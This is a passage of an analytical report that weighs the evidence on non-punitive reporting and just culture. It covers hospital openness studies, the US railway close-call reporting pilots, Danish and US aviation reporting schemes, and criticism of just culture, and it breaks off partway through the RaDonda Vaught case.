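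Research that measured openness instead of counting reports produced a more encouraging result. In *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019) studied 137 acute trusts between 2012 and 2014, using the same mortality index. Each additional point on their openness score was associated with 6.48% lower mortality, according to Bocconi University. This is some of the better evidence that open hospitals are safer, because it is based on deaths rather than reports.

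The link between openness and lower mortality is still a correlation, and staff may find it easier to speak openly where fewer things go wrong. Bocconi's summary suggests that the openness reforms England began in 2016 were a step in the right direction, but the data end two years before those reforms started. A better test would be whether mortality later fell most in the trusts where openness had increased most. Even that would be weak evidence about Mersey Care, because all of these studies cover acute hospitals, not mental health trusts.

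## Confidential close-call reporting on American railways

American railways offer the most direct evidence that protecting workers from discipline can reduce harm. Under the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, train crews can report a dangerous event, including some of their own mistakes, without being punished. The Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, piloted the system at four railways from 2007. Derailments fell by 41% at one pilot, by 30% at another during periods of high use, and by 20% at a third. Unlike most of the hospital studies, the evaluation counted accidents rather than reports. But only two of the pilots had a comparison group, and at one of those, derailments fell about as much in areas without the system.

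### How the system works

Railway workers had good reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, describe an industry in which managers gave orders and disciplined people who broke safety rules. A 1908 law made this worse, because injured railway workers get compensation only if they prove the railway was negligent, and the amount depends on how the two sides share the blame. By 2002 the rate of accidents caused by human error had improved little in a decade, and the FRA's accident database recorded what had happened but not why.

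The FRA borrowed the idea from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Railway workers send reports to an outside agency, originally the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. Analysts there interview the worker if they need more detail, merge reports about the same event, and remove anything that could identify the worker. The report then goes to a peer review team of union members, managers and an FRA inspector, who look for causes by repeatedly asking why the event happened. The team recommends corrective actions, senior managers decide which to carry out, and the railway is supposed to track the results.

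Removing names from reports is enough to protect an engineer who briefly broke a speed limit without anyone noticing, but not a crew that has damaged equipment, because managers will need to know about the damage. The crew must tell a manager promptly and also file a report, and in return the railway waives discipline. The FRA also waives its rule that engineers who break certain operating rules must lose their certificate to drive trains. Of 1,630 reports at three of the pilots, 44% concerned events of this kind, and the other 56% concerned events that the railway would probably never have heard about otherwise.

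Each railway negotiates the exact terms with its unions and the FRA, and NASA refers workers to their railway's agreement for the conditions. In the pilots, events that managers knew about were not protected if they injured someone or caused damage above the FRA's reporting threshold, which was $9,200 in 2010. Two crews could therefore make the same mistake and only the one that did less damage would escape discipline, which is the dependence on outcome that Marx objects to. The system is better described as non-punitive reporting with fairly tight limits than as a full just culture, since it does not change how managers judge the acts it leaves out.

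### What happened at the four pilots

Between 2007 and 2011 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) recruited parts of two freight railways, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railways, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, for pilots that each lasted about five years. The railways asked for confidentiality, so Ranney and colleagues call them Sites 1 to 4 and do not reveal which is which.

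Researchers measured safety with the railways' own accident records, including accidents too minor for the FRA to require a report. A derailment occurs when at least one wheel leaves the track. Most happen in yards, where crews sort cars into trains, and need only minor repairs. A derailed car is much harder to hide than a near miss, so derailment counts depend less on crews' willingness to report. If crews became more willing to admit small derailments, the recorded number would have risen, and the figures would understate any benefit.

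| Pilot | Outcome | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Change in comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Human-factors derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | -41% | +9% (not significant) |
| Site 2 | Derailments caused by run-through switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | -30% | No comparison |
| Site 2 | Injuries to train and yard crews, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | -18% | No comparison |
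| Site 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | -20% (not significant) | No comparison |
| Site 4 | All derailments per year | 22 | 15 | -32% | -40% |
| Site 4 | Human-factors derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | -41% (not significant) | -39% |

The best evidence comes from Site 1. Ranney and colleagues compared the three years before the pilot plus its first six months, when no corrective actions had begun, with the following 4.75 years. They measured derailments per car moved because traffic varied a lot. The rate fell by 41%, a drop that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, while a similar yard on the same railway had no significant change. Site 1 had also made changes that could plausibly prevent derailments. It put a camera where a foreman had moved a switch without seeing that a train was still there, and fitted reflective targets so that crews could tell which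 way a switch was set.

At Site 4, derailments caused by human factors also fell by 41%, but they fell by 39% in the parts of the region outside the pilot. Without that comparison, Site 4 could have looked like another success. Ranney and colleagues concluded that the system had made no difference to derailments there.

Site 4 also had the highest reporting rate, at about 3.1 reports a month per 100 eligible workers. None of the other pilots averaged more than 1.4 in any period. According to the evaluation, some workers at Site 4 treated the system as a way to avoid discipline and gave few details, so the peer review team could not work out what had gone wrong. Union members did not help carry out corrective actions, and managers introduced a harsher disciplinary system at the same time. After one dispute over a report, a worker lost six months of work. The share of surveyed workers willing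 to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83% at Sites 1 and 2.

Site 4's failure was less clear from the safety-culture surveys. Workers at both Site 4 and Site 1 rated their supervisors as significantly fairer and easier to approach at the end of the pilot than at the start. Response rates ranged from 17% to 69%, so respondents may not have been typical, but the contrast between Site 4's ratings and its failure is another reason not to treat better survey scores as evidence of fewer accidents.

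Disciplinary hearings became less common at two pilot sites. At Site 3 they fell by 39%, from 3.3 a month to 2.0, which avoided about 89 hearings at an estimated cost of $10,000 each. Managers at Site 1 estimated a reduction of about 90%. Like the fall in suspensions at Mersey Care, these reductions are good evidence that the railways kept their promise to waive discipline, but they do not show that crews made fewer mistakes, because waiving discipline reduces hearings almost automatically.

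### From a damaged switch to a derailment

Site 2 provides the clearest account of how protection from discipline could prevent an accident. A switch is a set of movable rails that sends a train onto one track or another. If a crew drives through a switch that is set for the other track, which railway workers call running through a switch, the wheels force the rails across and can damage the mechanism. That train may continue without trouble, but the next one can derail.

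Before the pilot, a crew that admitted running through a switch could expect discipline. Workers told the evaluators that crews sometimes tried to repair the switch themselves and said nothing. Crews were not trained to repair switches, and some of the repairs failed.

Under the new system, the crew could call a supervisor, file a report and avoid punishment. The railway then sent qualified staff to repair the switch at once. The people interviewed at Site 2 said this is why derailments caused by damaged switches became less common.

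Most of the benefit here came from the protection, because nobody had to wait for an outside analyst to remove names or for a peer review team to meet. The peer review team did recommend ways to stop crews running through switches, such as better lighting and painted switches, but its members were not sure that these worked, because crews kept running through switches. The railway seems to have prevented accidents that would have followed the run-throughs, but not the run-throughs themselves.

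This is unusually complete evidence for how reducing workers' fear reduces harm. Workers became more willing to report, the railway learned of previously hidden damage that it had an obvious way to repair, and the type of derailment that the repair should prevent became less common. The evidence is weakest on the repairs, because the evaluation relies on interviews and has no log of how quickly the railway fixed each switch.

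Report counts can be misleading. The recorded number of run-through switches at Site 2 rose as crews admitted to them, and some people concluded that the reporting system was making the railway less safe. The rise was even larger at Site 1, where recorded incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches went from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while the cost of all human-factors incidents fell by 53% for the same amount of traffic. That fall in cost is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.10 even after Ranney and colleagues excluded one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million.

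### How much the periods and the snow matter

The 30% fall at Site 2 is the difference between periods of low and high use of the reporting system, not simply between the periods before and after the pilot began. Ranney and colleagues counted a month as "high use" if workers reported at least one run-through switch to the system. The low-use period covered almost four years before the pilot and seven scattered months during it.

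Choosing periods this way is suspect because researchers can move bad months out of the period they want to praise. Here the choice probably made little difference to the size of the effect. If derailments in the seven low-use months matched the average for the whole low-use period, the fall across the entire pilot would still be about 26%. The definition also does not obviously favour the reporting system, because a crew almost certainly damaged a switch in any month with a report.

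At the old rate, those seven months would produce only five or six derailments, far too few to establish that the benefit disappeared when workers stopped reporting. The evaluators nevertheless say that derailments returned to their old rate, and they liken the system to an exercise programme that works only while people keep it up.

The small number of derailments also weakens the main result. The published rates work out to about 43 derailments in the low-use period and 25 in the high-use period. Without an adjustment for snow, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Ranney and colleagues obtained a significant result (p = 0.02) by adjusting for snowfall, which was unusually heavy during the pilot and can cause derailments. The adjustment also increased the estimated reduction from 30% to nearly 50%.

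Some adjustment for weather is reasonable, but the researchers' model assumes that derailments rise in direct proportion to snowfall. That is a strong assumption, because crews also run through switches when there is no snow. The mechanism is believable and the raw figures move in the expected direction, but the statistical evidence depends on how the researchers adjusted for weather.

For injuries, Ranney and colleagues divided the time differently. They counted as low use the years before the pilot and 1.3 years of the pilot when the railway was not carrying out corrective actions likely to prevent injuries, largely because many members of the peer review team had left at once. Injuries were 18% lower in the pilot's remaining three years, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). If the injury rate in those 1.3 years was the same as before the pilot, injuries fell by about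 13% across the whole pilot.

This may be a real benefit, since the railway had improved the safety briefings that crews hold before a job. But peer review team members helped decide which corrective actions were relevant to injuries, and therefore which months counted as high use. Injury rates did not improve at Sites 3 and 4, and managers at Site 1 supplied no injury data because they thought their corrective actions had little to do with injuries. Most of the evidence that the system reduced harm therefore concerns derailments, few of which hurt anyone.

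### Other explanations for the results

The pilot railways volunteered. The FRA looked for railways with a strong interest in taking part and enough trust between managers and unions to negotiate an agreement, and it took several years to find four. These railways might have improved without the reporting system. The system may also work best at railways like these, so it might achieve less where managers and unions are more hostile to each other.

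The system was not assigned at random, and another safety programme could plausibly explain the best result. Site 1 ran that programme during the pilot, apparently from about the second year. Ranney and colleagues rejected one candidate comparison yard because it had a competing safety initiative, and the yard they kept apparently had none. The comparison can therefore show that something at Site 1 reduced derailments, but it cannot separate the effect of close-call reporting from that of the other programme.

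The evaluators reply that the two yards had similar traffic and staff numbers and answered to the same senior manager. These similarities rule out many explanations, such as a new policy across the region, but not the other programme.

An earlier report on one of the pilots, probably the same one, has somewhat less impressive results. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012) found that crews moved 31% more cars between human-factors incidents after corrective actions began, or about 24% fewer incidents for the same traffic. The p-value was 0.055, slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Two comparison sites got slightly worse, though neither change was statistically significant.

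The results could also have been affected by how railways classify derailments, since they must decide whether each one was mainly due to a human factor or to something else, such as a track defect. Managers who hold 90% fewer disciplinary hearings may also become less inclined to blame the crew, which could have moved some derailments out of the human-factors category without reducing the total. The evaluators could not check this because Site 1 provided no data on other derailments. There is no sign that it happened, but total derailments would have been a more reliable measure.

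Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison areas. The evaluators argue that the falls in derailments at three pilots support one another, and that Site 3 had the smallest fall because its workers sent in fewer reports about derailments and switches, much as a patient might improve less on a lower dose of a medicine. The argument has some force, especially since Site 3 did not protect workers who reported minor derailments. But Site 3 also had another safety programme, and derailments fell by 40% outside the pilot at Site 4, so a fall of 20% or 30% at a site with no comparison area could easily have had causes unrelated to the pilot.

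The FRA paid for both the system and its evaluation, and used the results to recruit railways and justify the programme's budget to Congress. The evaluators and the team that set up the pilots both came from the Volpe Center, a research centre in the same government department, and one of the five authors worked for the FRA. However, the FRA kept the two teams separate, and the Volpe Center hired outside contractors to help with the evaluation. The authors also published an unfavourable result for Site 4 and said which reductions were not significant. This makes deliberate bias less likely, but the evaluators still made many choices about periods and outcomes, often after staff had told them what seemed to have improved. The report disguises the railways and dates, so outsiders cannot easily check its findings against public accident records.

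The evaluation may have helped the pilots succeed. None of the railways kept good track of its corrective actions, and the evaluators told each railway in briefings which actions it had carried out and what seemed to be working. A railway that adopted the system without an evaluation team might benefit less.

The FRA was less careful in its publicity than the evaluators were. In a presentation for the agency, Reilly (2017) listed a "100% reduction in speed related decertification" among the safety results at one railway. Ranney and colleagues had rejected decertification as a measure of speeding because drivers who report to the system keep their certificates, so decertifications could fall to zero even if drivers sped as often as before. Speeding was the most common subject of reports in the pilots, but the evaluators found no reliable way to tell whether it had become less frequent.

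The pilot programs provide some evidence on whether people take less care when they no longer fear punishment. Ranney and colleagues checked for increases in accidents and injuries because of this concern and reported none at any of the four pilots. They could have missed a small increase, and the protection from punishment was limited, but there is no sign that it made crews reckless.

The system probably prevented some derailments. The fall at Site 1 was large, and the account of damaged switches at Site 2 is specific and plausible. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 41% fall is the best result from four pilots and another programme may have caused part of it.

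### What railways did with the reports

Both freight pilot sites eventually withdrew. Site 1 left partly because it doubted that a planned national database would keep its workers anonymous. Site 4 wanted every member of a crew to file a report to get protection, and the national unions refused. The system continued on passenger railways and grew. GAO, the US government's audit office, counted 23 participants in August 2022.

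Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, studied this larger programme. They classified 232 corrective actions that railways had taken in response to reports:

| Type of action | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative or organizational | New procedures, training, supervision | 43.5% |
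| Symbolic | Signs, job aids, notices | 27.2% |
| Engineering | Physical barriers, interlocks, sensors | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | Protective equipment, job safety briefings | 13.8% |

Only about one action in six changed equipment or technology in a way that could stop an accident even if someone made a mistake. The rest mostly depended on people reading, remembering or following something. Written communication made up 20% of all actions, and installing new equipment made up 2%. Multer and colleagues expected administrative changes to be the most common because they are often quicker and easier. The peer review teams also have little control over spending, and senior managers often want a budget and a risk analysis that team members have neither the time nor the training to produce.

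A weak type of action can still be useful. Site 1's reflective switch targets would probably count as symbolic, but they address the problem that crews could not see how a switch was set. The list may also omit some of the most valuable responses, such as the immediate repair of a damaged switch. Since railways chose which actions to submit, the percentages may not represent everything they did.

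A more serious problem is that only one of the railways Multer and colleagues studied, Metro-North in the New York area, formally tracked its corrective actions and analysed safety trends. It had hired a full-time manager for the system and built a display that lets every employee see where and when people report problems. Elsewhere, the peer review teams checked informally whether the actions had worked, for example by asking workers. American hospitals had a similar weakness and often failed to follow up the harm they had recorded.

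Delays also limit what a report can achieve. NASA takes 30 to 90 days to pass one on, partly because it holds every report for at least 30 days to protect the worker's identity. It can warn a railway about an urgent danger within about five days, but even that is too slow for a damaged switch that another train may cross within the hour. The direct call to a supervisor is therefore essential to the system, and it depends on protection from discipline rather than on anonymity.

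That protection is not always dependable. Some agreements are unclear about which events they cover, so workers have faced discipline after reporting events in good faith. At very small railways, managers can often guess who wrote a report from the time of day or the type of job. Positive train control, which can stop a speeding train automatically, now lets managers see speeding they would once have missed, so unions and railways have had to renegotiate whether a driver who reports it is protected.

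The later evaluation provides little evidence about harm, and its accident figures neither confirm nor contradict the pilot results. The FRA compared accidents per million train miles at participating and other railways. Participants had lower rates in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison did not account for other safety measures. Any difference may also reflect the kind of railway that joins. In 2017 all eight participants carried passengers, and passenger and freight trains face different risks.

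The number of reports is often mistaken for a measure of safety. Multer and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the growth in reports over time suggests the programme's success. The growth is also doubtful. Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut train services, and by May 2024 they had still not returned to their 2018 peak, although more railways had joined.

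### A new attempt on freight railways

In March 2023 all of the largest American freight railways committed to joining the system. This could greatly extend its reach, since freight railways employ most of the country's railway workers and had stayed away after the first pilots. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial for engineers and conductors at three terminals of one of these railways, which is not named.

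The railway planned a 12-month trial and later extended it to about 18 months. Its safety department took an active part, which had not always happened elsewhere, and each terminal had its own peer review team that knew the local tracks in detail. But many workers did not trust the promise of confidentiality and protection. Members of the peer review teams suspected that this was partly because the trial was short, as the company had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. The number of reports varied between terminals, and many had too little detail to analyse easily.

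Some workers never had the system properly explained to them, because the railway introduced it over two days by talking to crews between jobs, and anyone who was off work missed it. Useful lessons also failed to spread because the teams were separate. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem, but they did not recommend a wider change.

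The researchers collected data during the first nine months and studied how the railway ran the trial, not whether accidents fell, so their findings cannot show whether the system makes freight railways safer. The railway could still test this by comparing derailments at the three terminals with those at similar terminals outside the trial, using several years of records from before the trial. If the railway expands the system, it could randomly choose which terminals join first, which would provide the fair comparison that the original pilots lacked.

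## Non-punitive reporting in Danish air traffic control and US airlines

A 2001 Danish law required pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report safety problems, and barred the state from punishing them for most of what they reported. American railways offer this kind of protection by agreement. Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. US airlines run a voluntary programme with similar protection, but in 2009 federal auditors found that the regulator made little use of the reports. The published results for both programmes are mainly counts of reports and corrections, which don't show whether flying became safer. Accident counts can't easily show this either, because accidents are so rare.

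### What the Danish law protected

Danish pilots used to report some problems voluntarily. In autumn 1997 journalists obtained one airline's reports under freedom-of-information rules. Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), the transport minister's bill to the Danish parliament, gives the number of pilot reports as 356 in 1996, 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. The aviation authority blamed the fall entirely on fear of disclosure. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some of the decline seems to have begun before the journalists obtained the reports. At the 1996 rate, pilots would have filed about 237 reports by the end of August 1997, more than they filed in that whole year.

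Controllers also avoided reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because they feared sanctions. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on national television, and a parliamentary committee took it up.

Denmark's parliament passed its reporting law in May 2001. Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001) let the minister make reporting compulsory, made it an offence for officials to disclose the reports, and exempted people who reported as required from punishment under a list of flight-safety rules. Statens Luftfartsvæsen's *Bestemmelse om obligatorisk indberetning af flyvesikkerhedsmæssige begivenheder* (2009), an edition of the regulator's detailed instructions, required reports within 72 hours of someone noticing the event and set a fine for failing to report.

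Immunity covered only people who reported the event themselves. If a controller let two aircraft get too close and only the pilot reported it, the state could still prosecute the controller. If both reported it, both had immunity, regardless of who reported first.

The law excluded accidents and "incidents", a legal category for events that created a concrete danger of an accident. It also gave no protection to people who flew drunk, without a valid licence or in an aircraft without a valid certificate of airworthiness.

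Within those limits, the immunity was broader than just-culture protections usually are. According to the notes to the bill, it covered even intentional or grossly negligent acts, provided that no accident or incident followed. However, SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes gross negligence as excluded. The article is based on an account by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, and may reflect Naviair's own practice, since its investigators can give managers the name of a grossly negligent reporter.

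A controller who deliberately broke a rule could therefore be immune if the aircraft passed at a comfortable distance, but liable if they nearly collided. Marx objects to letting the outcome decide, but there is a practical reason to offer immunity only for smaller errors. Denmark had the most to learn from reports of these, because most are known only to the people who made them, whereas other rules already required staff to report accidents and near-accidents.

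The immunity may have mattered less than it sounds because, according to the bill's notes, the usual fines for such errors were 1,500 to 3,000 kroner. Naviair could still retrain controllers, restrict the positions they worked or take away their certification, as long as the purpose was to restore competence and not to punish. A controller might well fear these measures more than a small fine. The Danish parliament rewrote the immunity clause in 2020, partly to cover reports made under European Union rules.

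### Danish results

The figures of 980 and 15 come from the Global Aviation Information Network. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), an official paper for an international conference, is broadly consistent with them. It counts 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002. About 24% of these, or roughly 870, came from air traffic control.

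This 65-fold increase mostly reflects a change in what controllers had to report. The new categories included equipment failures and departures from procedure that controllers had rarely reported before. Reports of losses of separation, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

Reported losses of separation therefore about tripled. The true number fell only if the share that controllers reported more than tripled. That is possible, since controllers had been hiding losses, but the published figures include no independent count. Naviair's investigators examine radar and voice recordings only after they receive a report, so the recordings do not reveal unreported losses.

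It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to immunity. The same reform made reporting compulsory and confidential, and was meant to replace more than 20 forms with four. Naviair let controllers report from any computer and briefed them twice a year on what it had learned. Denmark's paper puts the increase in pilot reports at over 75%. Its baseline must differ from the one in the bill, because pilots filed about 2,500 reports in 2002, roughly 18 times the 139 counted in 1999.

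The most interesting result concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Early reports showed many situations that could have led to one, and in autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign aimed at airlines, flying schools and clubs. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by the regulator's director of quality and analysis, gives the number of incursions in Danish private aviation:

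| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The jump in 2003 may mean that the campaign taught pilots what to report. The later fall of 83% is more encouraging, and it left the number 61% lower than in 2002. But these counts apparently come from the same reports, so private pilots may have tired of filing them. That is less likely because the total number of reports from all of aviation did not fall, averaging about 3,700 a year, and because controllers also had to report incursions, so a pilot could not easily hide one from a staffed control tower. Most of the incursions were at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a drop in training there could also explain part of the fall.

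The regulator had received 20,722 reports by March 2007, but it did not plan to start grading them by seriousness until that year. The totals therefore cannot show whether dangerous events had become a smaller share of the reports.

### How US airlines review reports

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, an airline, a union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sign an agreement, and each sends a representative to a committee that reviews staff reports. The programme works alongside an older NASA scheme that gives limited immunity from penalties to pilots who report. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) counted 73 participating airlines.

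The committee has to agree on whether to accept a report and what correction to recommend. If it cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. What happens next depends on whether there is other evidence:

- If the report is the only evidence, the FAA takes no action and the airline may not use the report to discipline anyone.
- If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or letter of correction. The airline still may not use the report for discipline, but it may require extra training.

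The programme excludes "intentional disregard for safety", which the FAA had never properly defined. It gave two examples, including a first officer who claimed to have done a preflight inspection but had not checked the top of the wing for ice.

The committee had considerable discretion. For example, a mechanic died in El Paso in January 2006 while looking for an oil leak with the engine running, and the two pilots asked within a day for the programme to cover them. The committee agreed, although one FAA inspector thought the crew had been reckless. The FAA's member of the committee had previously flown for the same airline. Both pilots received warning letters. The auditors wanted the programme to exclude accidents, since federal investigators examine those anyway. The FAA replied that staff might be more candid in a confidential report than in an interview with an investigator.

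### What the auditors found

The FAA was not analysing the reports nationally. The reports stayed on the airlines' computers, and the quarterly summaries that FAA inspectors sent to headquarters usually gave the number of reports but not their subjects. One airline had 310 reports in a quarter and listed three safety improvements, but gave no information on the rest. A new system that combined data from 13 large airlines could measure the extent of known problems but could not yet detect new ones.

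The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General nevertheless described the programme as "highly beneficial to the airlines". This is weak evidence, because confidentiality rules prevented the auditors from seeing the airlines' data.

The auditors also found the same problems in one quarterly summary after another, especially altitude deviations and the use of checklists. In early 2006 one airline named missed checklist items as its most serious problem and planned to emphasize them in retraining, but they were still a problem in the next two quarters. The auditors thought such repetition would indicate an ineffective programme, but missed checklist items could become half as common and still appear every quarter. The FAA's inspectors did not examine whether the corrections had worked, so they could not tell whether progress was slow or absent.

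Trust was another weakness. Pilots at Delta, American, US Airways and Comair left the programme for a time over disputes about what an airline could do to a pilot who had filed a report. Many pilots saw extra training or a flight test as punishment. Delta's pilots stayed out from December 2006 to January 2009, which created a natural experiment. If Delta was already analysing its flight-recorder data, it could have compared its altitude deviations before, during and after the gap with those at an airline that stayed in.

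The FAA agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including one for a central database. In 2010 GAO checked whether several aviation safety databases, including this programme's, had standard data-quality controls. Better data would help the FAA find hazards, but good data quality is not evidence that anyone has removed them.

### Why accident counts rarely settle the question

If a country's airlines average two accidents a year, a reporting programme that prevents 30% of them would lower the average to 1.4. Even without the programme, chance would leave about one year in seven with no accidents and another one in seven with four or more, so a single good year is very little evidence that the programme worked.

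Ten years of data are not enough either. The expected number of accidents in the country would be 20 in the decade before the reform and 14 in the decade after it, but a gap at least that large would appear about 39% of the time even if the risk had not changed.

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level. For two periods of equal length, the standard formula gives the number of years needed in each:

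**years = 7.85 × (2 + 1.4) ÷ (2 − 1.4)² ≈ 74**

The 7.85 comes from the chosen standard, the sum in brackets reflects how much the counts vary by chance, and the difference is the effect to detect. The country would need 74 years of records from before the reform and 74 from after it. Even if it knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 39 years of records after the reform. By then it would have replaced its aircraft and most of its procedures, so nobody could attribute any change in the rate to the reporting programme.

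The wait is much shorter when events are more frequent. The table applies the same formula to a 30% fall from three starting levels. The third level comes from White House figures for the most severe errors by US controllers between 2001 and 2005.

| Event | Average per year | Time needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the example | 2 | 74 years each |
| Losses of separation, at the level Danish controllers reported | 45 | 3.3 years each |
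| Most severe US controller errors | 667 | under 3 months each |

Lofquist describes how Norwegian pilots and controllers thought air safety had noticeably declined over five years of reorganization, although accident and incident figures showed no such decline. The staff may have been wrong, but the figures were not enough to establish whether they were.

### What can stand in for accidents

Runway incursions and losses of separation happen often enough to count, but most counts depend on someone reporting them. Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, called European reporting of air traffic incidents patchy, so comparing Denmark's figures with its neighbours' would not have helped much.

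Radar software can find losses of separation without anyone's cooperation, but its counts are a fair test of a reform only if it covers the same airspace and applies the same definition before and after. The FAA began to use such software more widely around 2010. Recorded controller errors rose from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010 (Jansen, 2013). The controllers' union attributed most of the increase to new reporting programmes and some of it to software that detects losses too small for the human eye (NATCA, 2011). The union has an interest in that explanation, but Rosenkrans (2012) confirms that a new programme for controllers, similar to the airlines' programme, had produced far more voluntary reports. The FAA had also reclassified 147 landings in California as errors, which accounts for almost a quarter of the rise.

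Flight recorders have the same advantage and are the natural way to test the airline programme. An airline can check whether recorded altitude deviations became rarer after it retrained its crews. Recorders are less useful for skipped checklists, which may leave no trace in the data, or for misheard instructions that the crew corrects in time.

None of these events is an accident. If altitude deviations halve, the risk of a collision may fall by much less, because most deviations happen with no other aircraft nearby.

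### Hazards found and fixed

Many people in aviation think this demand for statistics is misguided. In their view, if a pilot reports that two taxiways are easy to confuse and the airport repaints them, the hazard is gone, and nobody should have to wait 74 years for proof. Christensen quotes Bobbie Allen, a US safety official who complained in 1966 that the industry ignored near-disasters that left "a live crew and an intact aircraft to tell the story".

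This argument is good when the hazard is specific, nobody would have found it without the report, and the correction physically removes it. One such case shows that reporting can prevent harm, as the prompt repair of damaged switches did on the railways, but it does not show how often this happens. Airlines and regulators choose which successes to publicize, and the three improvements from 310 reports leave 307 unaccounted for. Inspections or radar data would have revealed some hazards anyway.

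Corrections can also fail, particularly if they are only reminders. Christensen listed the difficulty of choosing the best response as a potential weakness of the Danish system, and asked whether the regulator was repeating "the same old solutions". To find out whether a correction worked, the regulator would have to keep counting how often the hazard occurred afterwards, preferably using recorder or radar data.

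## The criticism that just culture became a management slogan

Critics of just culture disagree about what is wrong with it. Some say it gives managers a respectable way to discipline people. Others say it excuses staff who ignore basic safety rules, or that it leaves out the patients they injured. Another complaint is that many organizations adopt the name and little else. Van Baarle, Widdershoven and Molewijk (2025), in *Why 'just culture' needs philosophy*, call just culture a buzzword that "risks becoming a management slogan".

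Most of the evidence for these criticisms comes from interviews and argument rather than counts of harm. But if many hospitals changed only their vocabulary, their injury rates provide little evidence of the policy's effect. Supporters can then say that few organizations have properly tried just culture, so it has not failed. This defence is fair only if someone decides what counts as properly trying it before seeing whether harm fell.

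### Who decides which acts are acceptable

Most guides to just culture tell organizations to draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) objects that no act is inherently culpable. Someone has to judge the act afterwards, so he thinks the critical question is who draws the line rather than where it goes.

The usual decision trees still require judgement. One standard question is whether the person knowingly broke a procedure, but workers constantly adapt written procedures to get the job done, and calling an adaptation a violation assumes that the rule was right. Another question is whether the person's training was deficient, but what one assessor calls deficient another may consider normal for the industry.

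Dekker gives the example of a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand and was charged with manslaughter after three patients died during or soon after operations. But the hospital also lacked quality controls, and the surgeon testified that the assistants were medical students instead of regular junior staff. The deaths could equally have led to better supervision, or to stricter checks on doctors arriving from abroad. A manager choosing between such explanations has an obvious reason to prefer one that doesn't require changes to staffing or budgets.

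Dekker accepts that the need for judgement does not make every decision arbitrary. A hospital could give several assessors the same cases, with the outcomes hidden, and see how often they agree. They may not agree often. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (2025) notes that professional groups can disagree about what is acceptable, and that people judge an act more harshly when it ends badly.

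*Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms* (Heraghty, Rae and Dekker, 2020) analysed the perceptions of people involved in five workplace accidents that organizations had handled with retributive methods. It found damage to individuals' mental health, to organizational learning and to performance. This is good evidence that a just-culture policy can coexist with a process that workers experience as punishment. It does not show how often that happens, because the researchers chose accidents that had been handled this way. They also had no similar accidents handled differently for comparison.

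Managers could discipline people long before just culture existed, so the policy is an improvement if it restrains them. UNC Medical Center's documentation rules restrained them to some extent. The railway and airline programmes went further by giving unions and the regulator a say in discipline, which took much of the decision away from the line manager.

Dekker recommends something similar, with peers involved in the decision and a safety department outside the chain of command. This answers much of the objection about managers' power, though it doesn't guarantee a fair judgement, since peers can be too lenient with one another.

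### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

An employer that gives up its own power to punish staff cannot stop the state from punishing them. The best-known example is the case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. On 26 December 2017, Vaught was supposed to give Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, the sedative Versed before a scan. She typed "VE" into a computerized medicine cabinet, which listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not appear, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs, searched for "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. Murphey went into cardiac arrest and died the next day.

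Vaught told other staff she had given vecuronium, and admitted several errors. The hospital dismissed her eight days later. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, though the law required it to, and it told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It also reached a settlement that prevents the family from disclosing details of the death. An anonymous tip later led to the investigation and charges, according to *Why a nurse's recent homicide conviction could make America's hospitals even less safe* (Barber, 2022).

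The authorities then disagreed about how to classify what Vaught had done:

| Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|
| Tennessee nursing board, at first | No further action |
| Prosecutors, 2019 | Charges of reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult |
| Nursing board, 2021 | Loss of licence and a $3,000 fine |
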